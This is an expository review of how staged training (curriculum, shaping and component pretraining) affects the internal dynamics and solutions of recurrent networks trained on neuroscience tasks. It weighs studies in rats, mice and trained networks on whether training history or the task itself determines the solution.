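# Curriculum, Shaping and Path Dependence of Task Representations in Trained Recurrent Networks

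## Recurrent networks, staged training and the question of path dependence

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a set of simple computing units connected in loops, so the network's activity depends on earlier inputs. Neuroscientists train these networks on the decision and memory tasks they give to laboratory animals. They then compare the activity inside the network with recordings from the brain, often from prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible, rule-guided behaviour. The modeller specifies the task, and training determines how the network performs it.

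The course of training may influence the result. Animals usually learn a difficult laboratory task through a series of easier ones, whereas most model networks train on the difficult task from the start. Two networks with different training histories may reach the same score but compute their answers differently, a possibility called path dependence.

A task from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) is enough to introduce the ideas. Monkeys saw a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The network version has two noisy inputs, one for motion and one for colour. Each varies randomly from one time step to the next around an average that is fixed for the trial, and the size of that average is the strength of the evidence. Two further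 inputs, each 0 or 1, indicate which kind of evidence is relevant. At the end of the stimulus, the network should output +1 if the relevant evidence favours choice 1 and −1 if it favours choice 2, regardless of the irrelevant input.

### The network and its training

The usual model in this field is a "leaky" network. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, a tutorial on these methods, give its equation as

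$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt} = -\mathbf{r} + f(W_r\mathbf{r} + W_x\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here **r** lists the activity of each unit, and **x** lists the inputs, of which the dots task has four. The matrices *W<sub>r</sub>* and *W<sub>x</sub>* hold the strengths of the connections among the units and from the inputs, and **b** is a constant offset for each unit. The function *f* applies a nonlinearity to the summed input, for instance by flattening it at high and low values or by setting negative values to zero. Without it the network could compute only linear functions. The leak term, −**r**, makes the activity of a unit that receives nothing decay towards zero, at a speed set by the time constant τ. A separate readout, **y** = *W<sub>y</sub>***r** + **b**<sub>y</sub>, computes the network's answer as a weighted sum of the activity of all the units, plus an offset.

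A computer runs the equation in small steps of length Δt. Writing α for Δt/τ, each step is

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r}(t) + \alpha f(W_r\mathbf{r}(t) + W_x\mathbf{x}(t) + \mathbf{b})$$

With a τ of 100 milliseconds and a time step of 10 milliseconds, a unit keeps nine tenths of its old activity at each step and takes one tenth from its new input. Networks of this kind are small. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026), for example, uses networks of 64 units with a τ of 100 milliseconds for a set of decision tasks, some context-dependent, and trains ten networks per task from different random initializations.

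The leak matters for the dots task because a good answer requires a running total over the whole stimulus. The monkeys saw the dots for 750 milliseconds, and a single noisy sample is a poor guide to the average. A lone unit with a τ of 100 milliseconds would lose most of the total before the stimulus ended. The connections among the units therefore have to maintain it, which the random initial weights normally will not do.

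Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For a single output, the loss can be *L* = ½(*y* − *y*<sub>target</sub>)², where the target is +1 or −1. The gradient, ∂*L*/∂θ, is the rate at which *L* changes as each parameter θ (a weight or offset) increases. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction, Δθ = −η ∂*L*/∂θ, where the step size η is called the learning rate. It repeats this on fresh trials, thousands of times or more.

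In a recurrent network a weight acts at every time step, and its effect on the final answer passes through all the later steps. Backpropagation through time deals with this by treating the time steps as successive layers of one deep network that share the same weights, and carrying the error backwards from the last to the first. For a simple linear network without the leak, Yang and Wang write one backward step as

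$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{r}_t} = W_r^{\mathsf{T}}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{r}_{t+1}}$$

Over *T* steps the error signal passes through the same matrix *T* times, so it can explode if the weights are large or vanish if they are small. The formula also shows why training history could matter, since the gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier training produced.

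Animals learn from the rewards that follow their actions, without being given target outputs. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained networks the same way. Their decision network assigns a probability to each possible action (keep fixating, choose left, choose right), and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities. A correct choice earns +1, a wrong one 0, and a choice made too early −1. A second network predicts the reward, and training makes an action more probable when the actual reward exceeds the prediction. Networks trained this way also learned the context-dependent dots task. However, most work on path dependence uses target outputs, so some caution is needed in applying its results to animals.

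### What a solution looks like

A network of 64 units has 64 activity values at any moment, which define one point in a 64-dimensional space called the state space. As a trial runs, this point traces out a trajectory.

Researchers cannot visualise all 64 dimensions at once, so they plot a few. Principal component analysis finds the direction in state space along which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A principal-component plot shows the trajectories along the first two or three of these directions. Trajectories that cross in the plot may be far apart in a direction not shown. Mante and colleagues kept the first twelve components of their monkey recordings and searched within them for directions that tracked choice, motion, colour and context.

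To explain the trajectories, researchers look for fixed points, which are states where activity stops changing while the input is held constant. A search program can find them by minimising the speed at which activity changes. Close to a fixed point the network behaves almost linearly, so a small displacement δ approximately obeys dδ/dt = *J*δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the units affect one another near that point. Each eigenvalue of *J* describes how displacements along a particular direction change. They shrink if its real part is negative, grow if its real part is positive, and stay about where they are if the eigenvalue is close to zero. A fixed point is an attractor, a state towards which nearby activity moves, if every displacement shrinks, and a saddle point if displacements shrink along some directions and grow along others.

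In the trained dots network, Mante and colleagues found many fixed points along two lines, one present when the cue selected motion and the other when it selected colour. Activity pushed off the line returned to it, while activity pushed along the line stayed at its new position. Such a line is called a line attractor, and it solves the problem of the leak because position along it stores the running total of the evidence. Each line had an ordinary attractor at each end, one for each choice.

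The irrelevant input also moved the activity, and the network had to cancel its effect. After a brief pulse of input, activity relaxed back to the line, and where it landed depended on the pulse's component along a direction that Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. The cue changed the direction of this vector. In the motion context, it was aligned with the motion input and at right angles to the colour input, so a colour pulse left no lasting displacement.

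The cue could instead weaken the irrelevant input and leave the selection vector unchanged. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* compares these two mechanisms. It is hard to tell from recordings which one a brain uses. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to the monkeys' prefrontal activity and found that two of them did equally well. One changed the recurrent dynamics with context, and the other made subtle changes to the inputs. People who ask whether two networks have reached different solutions are asking about this sort of difference. Different weights are not enough to establish it, since renumbering the units changes the weight matrix without changing the computation.

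### Three practices called curriculum

The word "curriculum" covers several ways of staging training, and they alter different things.

Easy-to-hard ordering keeps the task the same but makes its trials harder as training proceeds. In the dots task, training would begin with strong evidence and move on to weak evidence. Ehrlich, Stone and colleagues (2021) tried this on a simpler task with one kind of evidence in *PsychRNN*, a paper introducing software for training these networks. They trained each of ten randomly initialised networks twice. In one run, the strength of the evidence fell from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 as accuracy improved, while in the other it was 0.1 throughout. The staged runs reached 90% accuracy at the hardest level significantly sooner.

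Shaping through partial versions removes part of the task and restores it later. A network might first be trained only on motion trials, with the irrelevant colour input still present, and then on colour trials once it has mastered those. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, did something similar with mice and leaky networks. Their task presents the same odour twice, for two or five seconds each time, and requires a response only if the durations differ. During shaping they left out the trials with matching durations, so every trial required a response.

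Component pretraining starts with separate, simpler tasks whose computations the target task combines. For the dots task, one of these might require adding up a single noisy input, and another might require remembering a cue. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) uses a version called "primitives pretraining", which builds simple task elements into artificial networks before giving them a task that combines those elements. The pretrained networks learned from fewer examples and handled new combinations without further training.

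The boundaries between these kinds of curriculum are not sharp, and the literature does not name them consistently. Ehrlich and colleagues, for example, treat "curriculum learning" and "task shaping" as synonyms. The distinction still matters for path dependence, because easy and hard trials of the full task require the same rule, while a partial version of the task may reward a rule that the full task penalizes. For example, a mouse that has encountered only non-matching odours can be right on every trial by always responding. We can therefore infer little about other kinds of curriculum from evidence about one kind alone.

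### Why animals need shaping and networks usually do without

An animal can learn from a reward only after it has produced the rewarded behaviour. Suppose a task needs four actions in a row and an untrained animal gets each one right one time in ten. It will complete the sequence about once in ten thousand attempts. If the trainer rewards the first action alone until it is reliable, then the first two, and so on, each stage needs only about ten attempts for a first success. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* argues that unguided exploration becomes impractical as the space of possible behaviour grows, whatever learning rule the animal uses, and that shaping limits the search at each stage. Trainers mostly design these stages by hand, from experience and rules of thumb.

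Laboratory animals on perceptual tasks also spend a large share of their training time learning procedural rules, such as how to trigger a stimulus, according to an earlier version of *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*.

A network trained with target outputs faces neither obstacle. Its inputs and outputs match the task from the beginning, and it can learn as much from a wrong answer as from a right one, because the gradient shows how to adjust every weight to reduce the error. So modellers usually start with random weights and present the full task straight away. Reward-based training does not always need stages either. Song and colleagues' networks started from completely random weights and reached their target performance on a simple motion task in about 7,000 trials. However, they had only three actions to choose from, and a random choice at the right moment often earned a reward.

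As a result, researchers often compare monkeys and networks that learned the same final task through very different training. Ehrlich and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was poorly understood whether differences in training lead to different strategies or neural representations.

### What counts as path dependence

One test for path dependence uses two copies of a network with identical starting weights. Copy A trains on the full dots task throughout, while copy B trains on the motion trials first and then on the full task. In the last phase both copies get the same data, loss and learning rate, and training continues until they score equally well. Path dependence is present if the copies then solve the task differently, for example if A turns its selection vector with the cue while B weakens the irrelevant input.

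Let θ₀ be the starting weights, *H<sub>A</sub>* and *H<sub>B</sub>* the two early histories, and *F* the shared final phase. The trained weights are θ<sub>A</sub> = *F*(*H<sub>A</sub>*(θ₀)) and θ<sub>B</sub> = *F*(*H<sub>B</sub>*(θ₀)). Path dependence requires that score(θ<sub>A</sub>) ≈ score(θ<sub>B</sub>) while solution(θ<sub>A</sub>) ≠ solution(θ<sub>B</sub>). Deciding whether two solutions differ is hard, and common similarity scores do not always agree.

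Comparing one pair of copies would prove little, because the order of random trials during training can also affect which solution a network learns. The comparison therefore needs many starting points, and networks with different training histories have to differ more than networks from repeated runs of the same history.

The experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues comes close to this design. Both runs of each network began from the same weights, ended on the same evidence strength and stopped at the same accuracy. But the researchers reported how fast the networks learned and did not compare the solutions.

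Several other effects can look like path dependence.

- **Forgetting** is the loss of an earlier skill under later training. A network that learns the motion trials and then sees only colour trials may fail at motion. Path dependence concerns how the network performs the target task, whether or not the earlier skill survives. A network could lose its score on an early task and still carry a trace of it in the way it solves the later one.

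- **Unfinished training** leaves networks at different distances from a good solution. Bowler and colleagues gave every network 1,000 blocks of four trials, and for the shaped networks the first 300 blocks were the partial task. The shaped networks ended up solving the full task without error. The unshaped ones still responded too early on some trials, although their error had almost stopped falling. The two groups had very different internal dynamics, but one of them had not solved the task, so the result does not yet meet the definition. Equal scores are no complete safeguard either, since two networks stopped at 90% accuracy may both still be changing.

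- **A difference in the last objective or the last data** can change the solution with no help from history. Mante and colleagues trained the same architecture only on strong evidence, without internal noise. Long accumulation was then unnecessary, and the network formed a saddle point between the two choices in place of the line attractor. Another version, which had to produce a particular output throughout the stimulus, ended with a single attractor in each context. These networks differ because their final training asked for different things. All of them still picked out the relevant input with a selection vector, so even here the verdict "different solution" depends on which part of the computation one compares.

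Researchers disagree about how often path dependence in the strict sense occurs. One view is that training history determines the solution. The work of Bowler and colleagues suggests this, since only the shaped networks settled into a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that activity keeps repeating. Another view is that the task determines the solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how gradient training tends to find simple solutions first, which can make separately trained networks collapse to effectively the same one. A third view gives more weight to chance and network settings than to training history or the task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) supports this view, because networks with the same task and loss developed different internal structures depending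 on how their training was initialised.

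## The case that training history selects the solution

The argument for history starts from the fact that the gradient depends on the current weights. Training on a new task mostly adjusts the dynamics that earlier training left behind, so networks with different training histories may settle on different solutions if the task allows more than one. The strongest form of this argument also claims that the content of early training matters more than the amount, and that later training on the full task does not erase the effects of early training.

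### An early demonstration on a memory task

In *Flexible shaping*, Krueger and Dayan (2009) broke a hard memory task into parts and taught them one at a time to a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM is an RNN with learned gates that control when a memory cell takes in, holds and releases a value. Krueger's doctoral thesis, *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (2011), describes the simulations in detail.

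In the 12-AX task, the network receives a stream of digits and letters and gives one of two responses to each symbol. If the most recent digit is a 1, the target is any X that directly follows an A; if it is a 2, the target is any Y that directly follows a B. All other symbols require the non-target response. The network has to hold a digit for a long time and a letter for one step. Shaping trained these skills separately before the full task, with four stages on holding the digit across gaps of up to 60 symbols, one on remembering an A and one on remembering a B.

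Unshaped networks took 186 epochs on average to learn the full task, where an epoch is about 150 symbols. Shaped networks took 39 epochs, plus the equivalent of 74 for the preparatory stages. Both groups trained until they made at most 5 errors in 30 consecutive epochs, so their final scores were comparable.

Shaping helped when Krueger opened a new block of memory cells for each part of the task and disabled the earlier blocks until the final stage, when all of them could change again. But when every block stayed active from the start, the shaped networks needed 235 epochs for the final stage alone, more than networks trained without shaping.

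These results concern speed of learning. The thesis also directly addresses path dependence, that is, whether shaping alters a network's internal representation of the rules even after all networks meet the same standard. The answer is tentative: measures of abstraction and generalisation "may also show differential effects".

### Component tasks and rat-like waiting

Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, compared rats with networks trained in different ways. They started from the premise that a rat brings a lifetime of experience to an experiment, while a network usually starts with random weights. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), reprinted by Neuroscience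 News, describes the same approach. The detailed results below come from the 2024 conference abstract.

The target task tests willingness to wait. At the start of a trial, the rat learns how large a reward is on offer, but not when it will come. It can wait, or give up and start a new trial. In the network version, the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.5 seconds. On 20% of trials, called catch trials, the reward never comes, so researchers can measure how long the rat or network will wait before giving up.

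The five reward sizes are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. A hidden block determines which of them are available, and it changes without warning after about 40 trials on average. Low blocks offer 5, 10 or 20, high blocks offer 20, 40 or 80, and mixed blocks offer all five. An offer of 20 occurs in every block, so if the wait for a 20 changes from block to block, the rat or network must have inferred something about the block it is in.

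Hocker and colleagues also worked out the best possible waiting time:

$$t^* = \lambda\left(\log[R\,p_r] - \log[\bar{R}_B\,\lambda]\right)$$

Here *R* is the offer, *p<sub>r</sub>* is the probability that a reward will come at all (0.8), λ is the mean delay, and *R̄<sub>B</sub>* is the average rate of reward in the current block. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{R\,p_r}{\lambda}\,e^{-t^*/\lambda} = \bar{R}_B$$

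The left side is the reward per second expected at time *t\**, as judged from the start of the trial. It falls as the wait goes on, and the best time to leave is when it has dropped to the block's average reward rate. With a mean delay of 2.5 seconds, doubling the offer lengthens the best wait by 2.5 × log 2, or about 1.7 seconds, and doubling the block's average rate shortens it by the same amount. The best wait for an offer of 20 is therefore shorter in a high block, where giving up soon leads to something better. Rats also wait less for a 20 in high blocks than in low blocks, so the ratio of the first wait to the second is below 1.

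The network had two LSTM layers, one representing the orbitofrontal cortex and the other the striatum, two brain regions involved in valuing and choosing actions. At each step it received the offer, its own previous action and the previous reward, and it output the probability of waiting. It learned the target task from rewards.

Hocker and colleagues split the target task into four computations and built a simple training task for each. One required the network to hold a value in memory, another to count elapsed time, another to integrate a stimulus, and the last to infer a hidden state. They call these "kindergarten" tasks, and the networks learned them from target outputs. The experiment compared three curricula:

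- the kindergarten tasks, then the stages that trainers used with the rats, then the target task;
- the rat stages and then the target task;
- the target task from the start.

The rat stages began with trials on which the reward always came, and then introduced catch trials. The hidden blocks came last.

Networks with kindergarten training earned reward at a higher rate than the others, and only they waited like rats. The other networks either ignored the blocks or waited longer for a 20 in high blocks than in low ones, the reverse of what rats do. The middle group went through the same shaping stages as the rats but did not wait like them, so formal shaping alone could not explain the rats' strategy. If training history selects the solution, the rats' strategy also depended on what they had learned before the experiment.

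More training of any kind might have helped, so the essential control is pretraining on irrelevant tasks. Hocker and colleagues ran this control and did not get rat-like behaviour. This supports the claim that the content of pretraining matters more than the amount, but the abstract describes the result in one sentence, without giving data or naming the irrelevant tasks.

The internal dynamics also differed. Details varied across 46 networks, but those with kindergarten training shared a pattern in the orbitofrontal layer. Low blocks always had point attractors, high blocks had point or line attractors, and mixed blocks had a saddle point. In the striatal layer, attractor position tracked the probability of waiting. Networks with simpler curricula lacked the orbitofrontal pattern, though the abstract again gives no data for this. It does report a test showing significantly more dynamical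 features, such as attractors, after kindergarten training than after the rat stages alone. Many of these features appeared during the kindergarten phase and were then consolidated by training on the target task.

One would expect that timing if early training builds structures that later training uses. However, errors on the kindergarten tasks remained in the loss during training on the target task, so the networks were still being trained to remember, count, integrate and infer. The inference task matters most here because it requires the network to classify the current block. An attractor for each kind of block is a natural way to do that, so continued training on the inference task would favor keeping those attractors.

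Training history was therefore not the only difference between the groups. A cleaner experiment would drop the kindergarten terms once the target task began and check whether the attractors survived. Another would add those terms to an unprepared network's loss from the start. The abstract describes neither experiment and does not mention the problem.

### What shaping leaves in the dynamics

The odour-timing experiments of Bowler and colleagues avoid this difficulty. All their networks had the same loss, noise and learning rate, and all trained on the full task for at least their last 700 blocks.

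The full task uses three kinds of trial, each with two odours separated by a gap: short-long (two seconds, then five), long-short (five, then two) and short-short (two, then two). Half of all trials are short-short, which require no response. The long-short trials are the difficult ones because a five-second first odour means that a response will be due, but only after the gap and the second odour. Each network had 128 units and received a noisy signal of whether the odour was on.

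In the 12 unshaped networks, activity moved towards a fixed point in a region of state space that produces a response while the odour was on, and back towards another fixed point when it was off. Such a network acts like a leaky counter, in which a longer odour makes a response more likely. This works on short-long trials, where the long odour comes last. On long-short trials, the first odour and noise could together push activity too close to the response region, and the network responded early. The closer activity was to the fixed point in that region when the first odour ended, the larger the false response.

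The 12 networks shaped on both short-long and long-short trials worked differently. With the odour off, their activity settled onto a limit cycle. When an odour came on, activity moved towards a fixed point off the cycle, and when the odour ended, activity returned to the cycle. The network responded during this return. The first odour affected where activity started when the second arrived, and so determined whether the network would respond after the second. When Bowler and colleagues left out the first odour, activity stayed on the cycle and the network did not respond.

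The best evidence that history has a lasting effect comes from following the shaped networks through training. The limit cycle was already present after the 300 shaping blocks, before the networks had trained on any short-short trials. At that stage they also responded on short-short trials, because shaping had not penalised this mistake. The next 700 blocks, on the full task, corrected it with a small change. In the first two principal components, activity traced a circle shared by all three kinds of trial, while the third component carried the response. Training on the full task reduced movement along the third component on short-short trials, which flattened the limit cycle but largely preserved the circle.

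Bowler and colleagues also tested whether the shared circle tracked elapsed time. They trained a decoder, a simple statistical classifier, to read elapsed time from the activity on one kind of trial, then tested it on another. The decoder can succeed only if the network represents time in much the same way on both. It did far better on shaped networks than on unshaped ones (p = 1.3 × 10⁻²³). Shaped networks also had the advantage when the decoder was trained and tested on the same kind of trial, but by a smaller margin (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴).

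A further measure, called tangling, captures whether similar states lead to different futures. If **x** is the network's state and **ẋ** its rate of change, tangling at time *t* is

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot{\mathbf{x}}_t - \dot{\mathbf{x}}_{t'} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t'} \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The value is high when activity passes through nearly the same point at two moments but moves off in different directions. A little noise can then send the network down the wrong path. Unshaped networks had more tangled activity (p = 0.02).

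The two groups looked alike in other respects. In both, many units were active only at a particular time in the trial, and units active at similar times tended to excite each other while those active at distant times tended to inhibit each other. The evidence for different solutions therefore comes from the dynamics of the whole population, and a study of individual units might have missed it.

### The content of the shaping trials

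If the content of early training matters, leaving out part of the shaping task should change the outcome. Bowler and colleagues tested this by shaping some networks on short-long trials alone and others on long-short trials alone. These networks then moved to the full task on the same schedule as the networks shaped on both trial types.

| First 300 blocks | Networks | Behaviour at the end of training | Dynamics |
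|---|---|---|---|
| Full task (no shaping) | 12 | Early responses on long-short trials, weak responses on short-long | Drift between two fixed points |
| Short-long and long-short | 12 | Solve the task | Shared ring, with a limit cycle when the odour is off |
| Short-long only | 10 | Much like unshaped networks | Activity much like that of unshaped networks |
| Long-short only | 11 | Some nearly as good as fully shaped networks, many poor | Ring in the good networks, none in the poor ones |

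A network trained only on short-long trials can succeed by responding whenever a long odour ends. The full task penalises this rule on long-short trials, where the long odour comes first. But networks trained this way first still used the rule after 700 blocks of the full task, and they ended up performing no better than networks trained without shaping.

Long-short trials are harder to solve by a shortcut because the network has to register the long odour and then wait through the gap and the second odour. This demand was enough to produce the ring in only some of the 11 networks, although all had the same curriculum. Bowler and colleagues attribute the split to random starting weights and noise during training. For this group at least, training history changed the odds of reaching a solution, and chance determined which networks reached it.

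The amount of practice on long-short trials, the hardest kind, is a poor explanation for the differences between the networks. If shaping on both kinds used equal numbers of each, then over all 1,000 blocks the fully shaped networks had about 1,300 long-short trials, the unshaped networks 1,000, and the networks shaped on short-long trials 700. Among these three groups, more practice goes with better performance. But the networks shaped only on long-short trials had about 1,900, and many of them still failed on those trials. Bowler and colleagues argue that a network needs two kinds of trial during shaping because it then has to find a representation of time that works for both.

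### Mice with a narrow history

The networks predicted that mice shaped only on short-long trials would learn to lick after any long odour and have trouble giving this up. Mice cannot do the full task without some shaping, so there was no unshaped group. Bowler and colleagues compared 4 mice shaped on short-long trials with 16 mice that had the standard shaping on both kinds of trial.

Shaping began with free water after the second odour. Later, the mice had to lick within three seconds of the odour's end to earn the water, and finally they also had to avoid licking beforehand. They moved on to the full task once they had earned more than 20 rewards in a row on two consecutive days.

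After eight days on the full task, the mice with narrow shaping were still licking after every long odour. This was correct on short-long and short-short trials but wrong on long-short trials, which make up a quarter of the total, so they scored 75%. The mice with standard shaping did significantly better (p = 0.002). Eight days is long enough for most mice to learn the task after standard shaping, but at 100 trials a day it includes only about 200 long-short trials. The narrowly shaped mice had never encountered such trials before, whereas the others had practised them throughout shaping. The result therefore shows that the habit withstood about a week of correction, but not that it was permanent.

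Bowler and colleagues also recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus and which mice need for learning this task. As in the networks, a time decoder transferred less well between trial types in the narrowly shaped mice than in mice with standard shaping (p = 0.009). One sentence of the preprint calls the narrowly shaped mice "LS-Only", which would mean long-short, but the methods and figures show that they were shaped on short-long trials. In the mice with standard shaping, activity traced a ring like the one in the fully shaped networks, and the first three principal components accounted for more of the variation.

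This neural comparison is weaker than the behavioural one. The mice with standard shaping received their recording probes only after they had passed 70% correct on the full task, whereas the narrowly shaped mice received theirs straight after shaping and were recorded from their first day of the full task. The two sets of recordings could therefore differ because the groups had different training histories, were at different stages of learning, or performed at different levels. The principal-component result also rests on four splits of data pooled across mice, not on four independent animals.

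Another experiment used unfamiliar odour durations. The fully shaped networks respond after any second odour longer than about 2.8 seconds, whether or not it matches the first. They should therefore respond wrongly to two long odours, two medium odours of 3.5 seconds each, or a single 10-second odour. Three mice that knew the full task well received each of these stimuli in two sessions, on a fifth of the trials and without reward. They licked far more on all three kinds of trial than on short-short trials.

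These mice had therefore not learned to compare the two durations, although the task appears to require it. The networks predicted this correctly, which is good evidence that the model resembles the animal. It is weaker evidence that training history selected the solution, because the unshaped networks also become more likely to respond the longer an odour lasts, and might well have made the same errors. A sharper test would use odours to which shaped and unshaped networks respond differently.

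### Different attractors for the same navigation task

Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors*, show how the content of early training can shape a network's dynamics. They trained a 512-unit network to guide an agent to a reward in a square arena. The agent could sense only the eight squares around it, and a signal indicated which of two places held the reward.

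Pretraining took place in an empty arena, where the agent wandered at random. Some networks learned to report the agent's position and others to report which wall it had last touched. Their loss was a weighted sum,

$$S = \alpha\,L_{\text{position}} + \beta\,L_{\text{wall}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{action}}$$

in which the last term concerns the agent's own movements. A typical position network had weights of 1, 0 and 0, and a typical wall network had 0, 0.8 and 0.2. All of these networks grew out of the same type of random network, which also served as a comparison.

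The position networks developed a smooth surface of slow points, where activity changes very little, and nearby places in the arena corresponded to nearby points on it. The wall networks developed four separate points, one for each wall. The random networks had no clear structure. When Xu and Barak removed the five largest components of the weight changes from pretraining, the networks' representations and scores moved back towards those of a random network. This shows that these changes caused the differences.

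Xu and Barak then used rewards to teach the networks several navigation tasks. A score near 1 means the agent took close to the best route, and −1 means it failed to arrive within 120 steps. The three networks whose dynamics they examined in detail scored as follows.

| Pretraining | Basic arena | Arena with a randomly placed bar | Enlarged arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.36 |
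| Last wall | 0.79 | −0.94 | 0.48 |
| None | 0.89 | −0.15 | 0.26 |

In the basic arena, the position network and the random network scored almost the same, although one had a smooth internal map and the other had no clear structure. The difference became obvious only when the arena changed. An agent that tracks its position can find its way around a new obstacle, while one that relies on walls can repeat a routine such as "go to this wall, then turn", which still works in a larger arena. Networks can therefore score equally on a task but solve it differently, and testing them on a new version of the task can reveal the difference.

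However, Xu and Barak froze the connections among the units after pretraining. Learning to navigate changed only the readout, so the attractors could not have disappeared. They chose this design to isolate the effect of internal representations, and because they saw pretraining as a stand-in for evolution and development. Their experiment shows that different early training can produce different dynamics and that these affect later behaviour, but it cannot show whether the differences would survive if the whole network kept learning.

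Xu and Barak also trained some networks from start to finish on the navigation tasks. These did as well as the others in the basic arena, but learned more slowly and failed in the stretched arenas. Xu and Barak report how these networks performed and how well their learning transferred to other tasks, but do not map the networks' attractors, so it is unclear whether full training on navigation produced a smooth map, separate points or something else.

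The pretraining groups differed in how the agent moved as well as in their goals. The agent usually walked in fairly straight lines when the network was learning position, and changed direction at random on every step when it was learning walls. Xu and Barak list one wall network that trained with the straighter walk, and it scored −0.37 in the enlarged arena, no better than the position network. One network is weak evidence, but the kind of experience during pretraining may have mattered as well as what the network had to report.

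### Unequal scores

In the two studies with the strongest evidence that training history selects the solution, the better-prepared networks also performed the target task better. The differences in dynamics between these networks and the others may therefore reflect whether a network succeeded at the task, regardless of its training history.

Hocker and colleagues do not address this in their conference abstract. They aimed to build networks that behave like rats, and for that purpose it is enough that one curriculum works and the others do not. Bowler and colleagues offer a partial answer, since the error of their unshaped networks had levelled off by the end of training. They also describe the strategy their networks use after short-long shaping as hard to improve with more training.

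A longer run would make that answer more convincing, because without one it is hard to tell whether an unshaped network was stuck or only slow. The networks learned from two trials at a time, so 1,000 blocks come to about 2,000 updates if each trial was used once. The learning rate was also very low, at 10⁻⁵. Under these conditions, error can stay flat for a long time and then fall again.

A defender of the history view can reply that this distinction matters little in practice, because animals and most networks have limited time to learn. If one curriculum leads to a good solution within that time and another does not, history determines which solution the experimenter will find. This is a fair point about why shaping matters, and it may be the right way to think about a mouse after eight days of training, but it does not show that history determines which of two equally good solutions is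 learned.

The networks shaped only on long-short trials suggest a different reading. They all had the same curriculum, but the ring appeared in those that performed well and not in those that performed badly. Perhaps any network of this kind that solves the odour task will have a ring, because the task requires one. Shaping would then make success more likely without affecting what a successful solution looks like. Training unshaped networks until some of them solve the task, and then looking for the limit cycle, would test this.

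## The case that the task selects the solution

The odour task may require a ring, which would fit the broader view that the task selects the solution. A task limits what a network has to keep track of, and gradient training tends to find the simplest dynamics that solve it. Networks with different starting weights, or even different designs, should therefore end up with the same computation. On this view, a curriculum can save time or help a network learn a task it would otherwise fail, but it leads to the same solution as successful direct training.

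The three-bit flip-flop, a standard memory task, shows why it is plausible that the task selects the solution. The network has three inputs that occasionally pulse up or down, and each of its three outputs must indicate the direction of the last pulse on the matching input. The network must therefore be able to hold any of 2³ = 8 combinations for an unpredictable time. Eight attractors, one per combination, are enough if a pulse can move activity from one to another, and it is hard to think of a simpler arrangement.

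Gradient training seems to favour this kind of economy. *KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dynamic collapse" for the tendency of trained networks to settle into low-dimensional solutions built from fixed points and similar elements. It splits the effect of a training step into two parts, one for how a disturbance travels through time and one for the role of the parameters. At every initial weight size tested, the parameter part limited the number of dimensions in which training changed the dynamics.

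### Different networks with the same fixed points

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested the idea by training 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks differed in design (the plain recurrent network and three gated ones, including the LSTM), size (64, 128 or 256 units), nonlinearity *f*, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starts, for 20,000 updates on the full task.

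The three tasks were the flip-flop, generating a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input, and a version of the dots task in which the network had to report the running total of the cued stream.

The geometry of the networks' activity, meaning how activity patterns are arranged in state space, varied a good deal between networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured it by keeping each network's main principal components and finding the linear transformation that best aligned two networks' responses to the same inputs. Networks clustered by design and by nonlinearity, although they all performed the same task. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs, gave similar results. On the third task, an untrained network could match a trained one better than two trained networks with different nonlinearities matched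 each other.

The fixed points varied much less. In the flip-flop networks, eight attractors sat roughly at the corners of a cube, and saddle points between them routed activity from corner to corner. The researchers started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where its activity went. The resulting transition probabilities were very similar across designs. In the sine-wave task, each input frequency had a single fixed point in the middle of a loop, and activity near it rotated at close to the required frequency. Networks trained on the third task had approximate line attractors, as Mante and colleagues had found in theirs.

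Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that properties shared so widely are "determined primarily by the task", and that brain circuits solving the same task should have them too.

Two details weaken the result a little. First, flip-flop layouts can be compared only between networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks that did not have the most common number. These were fewer than 10% of the population, but a network with a different solution would probably be among them. Second, on the third task, the layouts still clustered by nonlinearity. The plain networks also stored the total along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks spread it over many directions. The researchers reasonably count this as essentially one strategy carried out in different numbers of dimensions, but someone interested in the dimensions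 themselves would count two strategies.

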